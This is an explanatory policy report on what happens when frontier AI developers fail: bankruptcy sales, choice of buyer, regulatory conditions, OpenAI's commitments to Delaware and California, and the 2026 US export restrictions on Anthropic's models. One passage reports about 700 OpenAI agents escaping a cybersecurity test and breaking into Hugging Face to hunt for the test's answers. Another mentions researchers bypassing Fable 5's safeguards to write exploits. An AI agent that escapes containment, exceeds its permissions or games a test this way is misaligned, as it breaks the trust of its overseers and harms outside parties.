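A bankruptcy judge mostly agreed with the new GM in 2015, but the appeals court sided with the owners in July 2016. It held that the old GM had known about the defect, or should have, and so ought to have written to the owners before the sale instead of relying on newspaper notices. The sale order therefore couldn't stop the owners from suing. It also couldn't block claims about the new company's own conduct, or claims by people who had bought used cars after the sale.

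General Motors (2017) objected in its petition to the Supreme Court that the Second Circuit's ruling made an honest buyer pay for the seller's failure to send notices. The Court declined to hear the case. According to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit’s General Motors Decision Defines Limits to Free and Clear Sales*, the ruling leaves buyers' protection broad in normal circumstances.

An AI developer's test reports probably record known weaknesses in its models, much as GM's files recorded the faulty switch. The old GM could have written to the owners of its cars, but a developer can't know whom a future cyberattack will harm. A court might find that such victims aren't bound by a sale they had no chance to oppose. The buyer would also be running the model, so it could face claims over its own conduct.

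Leaving all safety claims with the old firm might therefore not protect the buyer, and the old firm might have no money left to pay victims. A better agreement would give the final bidders the full test reports and make the buyer responsible for harm that occurs after the sale, as the new GM was for later accidents. It would also set aside part of the price for earlier harm. In the example firm, setting aside $1 billion would halve what the suppliers recover, so they would probably oppose it.

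### Comparing buyers

| Buyer | What it offers | Main risk | What officials should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival developer** | Experienced engineers and security staff | Less competition; it may close the product and keep the customers | Whether anyone else would buy the firm |
| **Cloud company** | Cash, machines and secure sites | It may favour its own models or refuse to let other clouds run the service | Its plans for customers who use other clouds |
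| **Foreign or state fund** | Large sums that it can invest for many years | Pressure to share technology or move models abroad | Who controls the fund, and what its votes and board seats let it see |
| **Public body** | A duty to the public, and a willingness to guard models that earn nothing | Slow hiring, uncertain budgets and political interference | Who pays in later years, and who may order a model's use |

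A rival AI developer may be the safest buyer because it already knows how to guard a frontier model and can move customers to its own service. But selling to a rival may also harm competition the most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have nearly 90% of the revenue from selling other companies access to models, according to an estimate in Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”*.

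Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. If three developers each had 30% of a market, their shares would contribute 2,700 points. If one bought another, the figure would rise to 4,500. Under US guidelines from 2023, authorities presume that a merger is harmful when it adds more than 100 points in an already highly concentrated market.

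The rival could rely on the failing-firm defence, which holds that selling the developer to a competitor doesn't reduce competition if the developer would close anyway. Under the US guidelines, the firm has to be close to failure and unable to reorganise. It must also have looked for a less harmful buyer and found none willing to pay more than the assets would fetch in a liquidation. Suppose the example firm's assets would fetch $15 billion, a rival bids $25 billion and an investment fund bids $24 billion. The defence would fail, because the fund's bid is well above $15 billion. If the firm then sold to the fund, the cloud suppliers would get 2.5 cents on the dollar instead of five.

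The defence is also weaker when customers can easily switch developers. If the example firm closed, its customers would spread among several developers, whereas a sale would move most of them to a single developer. But closure would break up the firm's teams and leave its model weights without a commercial owner, so officials might accept some loss of competition to keep both under good management.

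A cloud company can sometimes win with a lower bid because it is also a creditor. Suppose one supplier holds half of the $40 billion in claims. If it bid $24 billion and gave up its own claim, the other suppliers would share the remaining $1 billion. They are owed $20 billion, so they would get five cents on the dollar, the same as under the $25 billion offer.

A fund has no security team of its own, so it would need to keep the firm's existing team or hire a capable operator. A public body could buy only the model that officials consider too dangerous to sell privately and leave the rest of the firm to commercial bidders. The price would depend on how commercially useful the model was, and would be very high if the model were the main reason anyone was bidding.

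### When a new owner loses access

A change of owner can also disrupt companies that depend on a developer's models. The AI coding company in Ramzanali's example was Windsurf. Anthropic cut off most of its access to Claude in 2025, after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. The purchase fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Windsurf's tool has since regained access to Claude.

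A larger dispute began in August 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, another coding tool. Cursor's contract with OpenAI let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and withhold its new Astra model. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

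IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that developers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI's models through their own accounts, and that the withdrawal would help Codex, OpenAI's competing tool. European law offered Cursor little help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

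OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended access on the day of the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that included Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies didn't publish the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. Cursor, now called Grok Build, kept access to OpenAI's models, but its users spent three months not knowing whether it would.

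Windsurf and Cursor changed hands, or nearly did, outside bankruptcy. In a section 363 bankruptcy sale, a court might refuse to enforce a clause like the one in Cursor's contract if it treated the contract as an ordinary service agreement. If it treated the contract as an intellectual property licence, the supplier could probably still block the transfer. Courts haven't settled which of these applies to access to an AI model.

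If a rival bought the example firm, it might cut off customers whose products competed with its own. Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan have drafted a non-discrimination rule, "AI neutrality", which Vanderbilt Law School compares to the rules that stop internet providers from favouring particular websites. The rule would require a developer that sells access to outsiders to treat similar customers alike in access, price, speed and quality. It wouldn't stop a new owner from closing the service to everyone.

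### A public cloud from stranded data centres

An AI crash could leave developers without money and data centres without customers. Ramzanali suggests that the government buy some of the data centres cheaply, perhaps at court-ordered auctions, and turn them into a public cloud. It would operate alongside private services, as public libraries do alongside bookshops.

He would build it on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to a mix of commercial and public computers. Congress could authorise the national laboratories, which already run supercomputers, and state computing centres to buy the sites. He warns public bidders not to push up prices, because if two agencies bid against each other for the same building, the extra money would be a small, unintended bailout of the failed company's lenders.

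A data centre bought cheaply can still be expensive to run. Electricity for one that used a gigawatt around the clock would cost about $526 million a year at six cents a kilowatt-hour, and the chips would need replacing within a few years. The plan therefore needs a permanent budget. It also needs enough researchers to use the machines, and a government could test demand by leasing a few sites first.

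The plan wouldn't rescue the example firm, which owns no data centres. But a government could run the firm's models on a public cloud if the firm's suppliers refused to keep serving it, provided the chips suited the models and the site was secure enough. Most research computing centres let in many outside users, which makes them a poor place to keep the weights of dangerous models.

### Publishing the weights

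If nobody bought the example firm, a government could publish its weights so that universities, small companies and other countries could use a model that cost billions to train. This would also save the cost of guarding the weights.

Publishing a model's weights is the only irreversible way to dispose of it. A government can cancel a licence, buy back a company or order a cloud firm to switch off a service, but once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it can remove only the official copy. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them online within about a week, and copies kept spreading even after Meta asked websites to remove them.

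The original safeguards wouldn't last either. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, often at little cost, and no monitoring team would see what people then asked it to do. If researchers discovered a year later that the model could help someone make a weapon, nobody could withdraw it.

Guarding the files for that year would cost about $400 million. By the end of the year, free models might have caught up with the flagship, in which case publishing it would add little risk. In the meantime, the government could let approved researchers use the flagship on secure machines, which would provide some of the benefit of publishing it without releasing the files.

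## Using regulatory approvals to impose conditions

Many sales, splits and rescues need regulatory approval. A competition authority may have to clear a sale to a rival, and a security committee may have to clear a foreign investor. An authority that can refuse a deal can also attach conditions to its approval. In a country with no AI safety law, these conditions may be the only way to get binding promises from a developer that doesn't need public money.

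Each authority can demand only terms that serve the purpose of the law it applies. A competition authority, for example, can't make a buyer hire more guards just because a model is dangerous. Officials who stretch a law beyond its purpose may lose in court, as the Pentagon did in California when it used a law against sabotage in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Who can ask for what

| Approval | Who decides | Terms it can lawfully set | Penalty for breach |
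|---|---|---|---|
| **State aid** (EU) | The European Commission | A recovery plan, losses for owners and creditors, and limits that protect competitors | The firm repays the aid with interest |
| **Merger control** | Competition authorities; in the US they need a court to block a deal | Sale of a business, licences, or fair access for rivals | Fines, up to 10% of worldwide turnover in the EU; an order to undo the deal |
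| **Foreign-investment review** | In the US, a committee of government departments (CFIUS) and the president; in the UK, a minister | Terms that protect national security, such as vetted staff and data kept in the country | In the US, fines up to the value of the deal or $5 million, whichever is greater; a forced sale |
| **Charity and company law** (US) | State attorneys general and the courts | Terms that protect a charity's assets, purpose and control | Court orders against the charity or its directors |
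| **Export control** (US) | The Commerce Department | Limits on who may receive a technology, and where | Fines, loss of export rights, and up to 20 years in prison for deliberate breaches |
| **Model release** | In the US, no agency with a clear legal power; in the EU, the Commission can restrict a model but doesn't approve it in advance | Voluntary promises in the US; measures to reduce serious risks in the EU | In the US, the threat of another power; in the EU, fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

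Some rescues need none of these approvals. If the US government lends to a developer with American shareholders, no state-aid authority reviews the loan, so the government has to put all its conditions in the loan agreement.

Merger conditions can conflict with security. When a sale would harm competition, authorities often make the buyer sell or license something to a rival, and for an AI developer that could mean handing over a copy of the weights. They could instead require the buyer to give rivals hosted access to the model on equal terms. Authorities in different jurisdictions may also require different conditions. When Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023, the European Commission accepted ten-year licences for competing streaming services, but the British authority approved the deal only after Activision agreed to sell its streaming rights to another company.

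Foreign-investment reviews can deal with security directly. CFIUS can require a company to restrict who enters a site, or to appoint a security officer whom the government has approved. It can also penalise companies that break its terms. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching terms the company had accepted when it merged with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. But CFIUS cannot review an American company's purchase of an American developer. Britain's 2021 law also covers domestic buyers, who must notify the government of many purchases of AI companies.

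Officials without a formal veto can still object in court. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*, they want to stop any buyer from weakening existing safety measures or mishandling users' data. They reserved the right to challenge a sale that doesn't protect consumers.

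### Europe's rules for rescuing a company

The European Commission's 2014 guidelines set out the conditions on which a member state may help a failing company. The state can start with rescue aid, which is a loan or guarantee that keeps the firm running for up to six months. Within that time, the firm must repay the loan or the state must send the Commission a plan to restructure or liquidate the firm.

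Restructuring aid can last longer, but the terms are stricter:

- The plan has to make the firm viable without further aid, and include a pessimistic forecast as well as the expected one.
- For a large firm, private sources such as its owners, creditors or new investors must normally cover at least half the cost.
- If the state repairs the firm's capital, shareholders and low-ranking lenders take losses first, and the state gets a reasonable share of later gains.
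- The firm accepts limits that protect its competitors, such as selling a business. It may not buy other companies during the restructuring, except where a purchase is essential to its recovery, or advertise the state's support.
- A firm that has received such aid generally can't get more for ten years.

Suppose the example firm were European and its plan cost $24 billion. Private sources would have to provide about $12 billion, even though the firm would be asking for help because private investors had refused to fund it. Its lenders could swap $10 billion of debt for shares, but the guidelines require the private contribution to have a similar effect to the aid. If the firm needs cash to pay for computers, cancelling its debt is a poor substitute.

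The firm would also struggle to show that it could recover, since its forecasts would depend on models it hadn't trained yet. The Commission could reasonably ask what would happen if the next model were late or disappointing. It couldn't set general AI safety rules through a state-aid decision, but it could find that a developer whose next model might be illegal to release has no credible recovery plan. Safety became part of Areva's rescue in a similar way, through the tests of the Flamanville reactor vessel. In 2020, in a case about the Hinkley Point nuclear station, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission can't approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental law. A court might extend that reasoning to the EU's AI Act.

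The guidelines generally exclude companies that belong to a larger group able to solve their problems, which would probably rule out Google DeepMind. They also exclude firms in their first three years, including new companies that take over the assets of failed ones. A government that bought a developer's useful parts, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce, might therefore be unable to give the new company restructuring aid if it ran into trouble in that period.

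The ten-year limit is meant to stop firms from relying on repeated rescues. It would be severe for a developer that has to pay for a new frontier model every year or so, although the Commission allows exceptions in unforeseeable circumstances.

The repayment penalty can also fall on the wrong company. In 2021 the European Commission ordered Italy to recover €900 million of illegal aid from the airline Alitalia, which stopped flying a month later. The Commission decided that the new state-owned airline, ITA, was not Alitalia's successor, so ITA owed nothing. A government that splits an AI developer to rescue it should decide in advance which successor would have to repay the aid.

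These rules can also affect rescues outside the EU. Under a regulation that took effect in 2023, the Commission can investigate foreign subsidies that distort the European market. It treats aid to a failing firm as especially suspect unless the firm has a credible recovery plan and private money covers a significant part of the cost. If the United States rescued a developer unconditionally, the developer could face restrictions when it tried to buy a European company.

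### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is the best example so far of officials using an approval to get safety promises from a frontier developer. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge its use of charitable assets. It first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. After pressure from both states, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

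Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization plan for over a year and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Under state law, she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in this case "all of humanity". *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate agreement with OpenAI, and the California Department of Justice (2025) published it in full.

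| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not profit. A nonprofit committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests | The same, plus a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions |
| **Control** | The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board | Much the same, and the nonprofit must approve any sale of the company or its material assets in writing |
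| **Notice** | Advance notice of significant governance changes | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a move out of California; quarterly meetings with senior managers |
| **Enforcement** | No stated penalty; the attorney general can sue for the charity's beneficiaries | A San Francisco court settles disputes; no fixed penalties |

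Any buyer of OpenAI, including a government, would have to deal with these terms. The 21 days start only when Bonta has all the important facts, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He would have time to ask a court to stop the sale, though he has no automatic veto. A firm losing money as fast as the example firm would lose about $1.4 billion while it waited.

The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can give up. The agreement also sets no minimum staff, budget or computer time for the safety committee. The company must provide reasonable services to the nonprofit for free, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree, but the committee is part-time and has to know what to ask for.

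OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California. This helps Bonta supervise it, but also protects jobs and tax revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI companies, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state that gains so much from a company may be reluctant to be strict with it, much like a regulator whose government owns shares in the company.

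Other states couldn't easily repeat this with every developer. The attorneys general had this power over OpenAI because a charity owned its business, but Anthropic, for example, has never been a charity.

### What happened after the restructuring

Critics attacked the deal immediately. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, and his lawyer said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025).

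A year later, a campaign website, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), compared the company's conduct with its promises. The nonprofit had met the deadline for a second independent director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, but nine of its eleven directors still sat on the company's board as well. The website also cited evidence from Musk's lawsuit about a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares.

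Some of the website's criticisms are weaker. It criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but describes the closures as taking place over roughly two years, so some came before the restructuring. It also objects that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) traces that change to a tax form covering 2024. The California agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording on the tax form may not have broken it.

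In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. The safety committee's power to halt a release was little help, because the attack began inside OpenAI's testing system and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. The committee could also review how OpenAI developed its models, but it couldn't stop an attack that the company hadn't noticed.

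Both states then investigated. Delaware served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California served one on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The 2025 agreement entitled Bonta to "timely information" and regular meetings, but didn't specifically require OpenAI to report such incidents.

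Bonta based the lawsuit on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which allow penalties that the agreement doesn't. The fines could still be small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, about what OpenAI earned in revenue every five minutes in the third quarter. A court could find many more violations if it counted every person the company misled. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more.

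An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major developer had found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He said OpenAI had published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)).

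### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

The US government used a faster and harsher power against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including those it employed in the United States, could use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

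The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). It couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports, based on a copy seen by Bloomberg, that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no specific reason for the restrictions.

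Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's use of these powers was new in several ways:

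- The department treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, rather than its weights or source code.
- It treated remote use of the model as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet generally wasn't one.
- It applied a rule about particular countries to foreign nationals everywhere.

Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress that no other departments had conducted a review, and that the law didn't require one.

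On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 30 June, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

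Customers had no warning and no say in the decision, and businesses that had built products on the models had to find replacements at once. A similar shutdown could endanger a weaker developer. If the example firm's flagship model brought in half its revenue, 18 days offline would cost it about $740 million in sales, equal to an eighth of its cash. If free rivals take about four months to catch up with a model, the shutdown would also use up 15% of that model's most valuable period.

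To get the controls on its models lifted, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. According to Spencer Fane, it also promised to give officials access to frontier models before release, quickly share information about ways to bypass its safeguards, and set aside computing power for joint research. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the technique behind the dispute more than 99% of the time. The government can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its promises, but it hasn't said which circumstances would count.

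### Was the threat serious enough?

The restrictions came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software weaknesses and write programs that exploited them. The government could reasonably worry that foreign intelligence services would do the same, and a short emergency order would give Anthropic time to fix the problem.

Anthropic's tests, however, showed that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If weaker models were as useful to attackers, taking Fable 5 offline would have prevented little harm. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and repeating the researchers' examples on a weaker model doesn't prove that the weaker model could do everything an unrestricted Fable 5 could. An independent laboratory could have compared the models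 on new tasks before or soon after the order.

Even some critics of the process accepted that the danger was real. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says the action may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have done something similar. It mainly objects to letting a president make such decisions in secret, particularly a president whose officials were already fighting Anthropic in court.

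### GPT-5.6 and the missing standard

The restrictions on Anthropic also affected OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models offline, so refusing would have looked risky. Claims Journal reports that both companies objected that the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

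According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Its author, who had worked in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, thinks even the administration didn't know. He argues that without a standard, officials will always find it safer to refuse, while the developer loses part of the few months in which a new model earns back much of its cost. He adds that staff at the government's AI testing centre, the obvious body to judge the models, were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

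The executive order gave officials until 1 August to create a testing process. The Center for American Progress reports that they finished a framework in early August but kept it secret. Developers might know the rules of a secret framework, but customers, investors and Congress couldn't tell whether officials were applying them fairly.

Officials have considered a more predictable system. In July, according to Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. *What Should Be Done* proposes that the government license several private auditors, who would first check whether developers follow their own safety plans. This would use experts the government can't easily hire, but the plans may be too weak, and auditors who depend on developers for work may be reluctant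 to fail them.

### How to write a condition

OpenAI's promise to appoint a second independent director was easy to check because it specified a number and a date. Even hostile critics accept that the company kept it. Nobody can judge as confidently whether OpenAI has kept its promise to "undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". But nine directors still sit on both boards, so the appointment also shows that a company can meet a precise target without achieving the target's purpose.

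A usable condition needs a measurable test, a named assessor, a deadline and a remedy short of closure. The table applies these requirements to the security of the example firm's model weights.

| Part of the condition | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | "Adequate security" | A team of professional hackers fails to copy a test file from the servers in 20 working days |
| **Assessor** | "To the government's satisfaction" | A laboratory named in the agreement, with a substitute if it is unavailable |
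| **Deadline** | "Until further notice" | A result within 30 days of the request |
| **Remedy** | Withdraw the model | Limit the model to verified customers, fix the fault and repeat the test within 14 days |

A test should reflect how an attacker would behave. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The test therefore needs to cover repeated attempts, new techniques and how quickly the developer bans the account. It should also cover models the company uses internally, since the Hugging Face attack came from a test rather than a public product.

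The assessor should get the same fee whether the model passes or fails, and send the results to the developer and the government at the same time. Neither should be able to replace the assessor just because it dislikes a result.

Deadlines should bind officials as well as the developer, and the agreement should specify what happens if the assessor is late. In EU merger control, a deal generally goes ahead if the Commission misses its deadline. Automatic approval would be too risky for a dangerous model, so the agreement could instead allow a limited release to verified customers or a short extension for stated reasons.

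The remedy has to be technically possible. Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users in 90 minutes, so the order worked as a complete ban. Officials should require developers to build and test narrower controls in advance, such as switching off a dangerous feature or restricting access by customer. Officials still need an emergency power to shut a model down completely, with a time limit like the 72 hours that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

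A developer should also be able to appeal. The Center for American Progress recommends compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override. Officials may need to keep details of a weakness secret until the developer has fixed it, but they can still publish the legal basis for the restriction, how long they expect it to last and what the developer must do to end it.

### When money and safety wait for each other

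Suppose the example firm needs to release a nearly finished model to win back customers. The regulator won't allow the release until outsiders have tested the model and the firm's security, which will take 90 days and cost $500 million. The government won't pay any rescue money until the regulator approves the model, because an unreleased model earns no revenue to repay a loan. The tests raise the firm's losses to about $2.2 billion a month, so its $6 billion in cash runs out about a week before the results arrive.

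Each official's position is sensible, but together they could bankrupt a firm whose model might have passed the tests. Approving the model early would make the tests a formality, and paying the full $24 billion first would lose the government its leverage. Staged payments can break the deadlock if the first covers the safety work and the rest follow as results come in.

| When | Payment to the example firm | If the firm fails the test |
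|---|---|---|
| On signing | $0.5bn, only for security and testing | – |
| Day 60, after it passes the security test | $2bn, for one month of training | Training stays paused while the firm fixes the fault and takes the test again |
| Day 90, after outsiders approve the model | Up to $21.5bn, in monthly payments | The firm keeps serving customers with older models; the government decides whether to fund repairs, a sale or custody |

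This plan puts at most $2.5 billion of public money at risk before the final result, instead of $24 billion. It requires the firm to pause training at the start. The pause saves money only if the cloud suppliers or a bankruptcy court let the firm delay paying for the idle machines.

In the last test, $21.5 billion depends on one report, so the firm, its lenders and ministers would all want a pass. The agreement could reduce that pressure by allowing partial results. If the model were safe except for its ability to attack computer networks, the firm could release it without that ability and receive part of the money.

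The regulator can promise that its approval of a particular version will stand unless it publishes new evidence, and that the firm will have a fixed time to respond. It can't promise that approval will be permanent, because researchers may later find a new danger. But lenders can plan around this limited promise more easily than around an unlimited right to reimpose controls.

Authorities can also get stuck waiting for one another. A competition authority may want to know which bidders are acceptable on security grounds, while the security committee waits to see which bidder wins. Both can review all the serious bidders at the same time and give approvals that take effect once all of them have been granted. One official should check that their conditions are compatible, so that the competition authority doesn't order the firm to license its weights to a rival while security officials forbid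 new copies. Europe's rescue aid can keep a company operating for six months in the meantime, but the example firm loses money so fast that the authorities should agree on a much earlier deadline.
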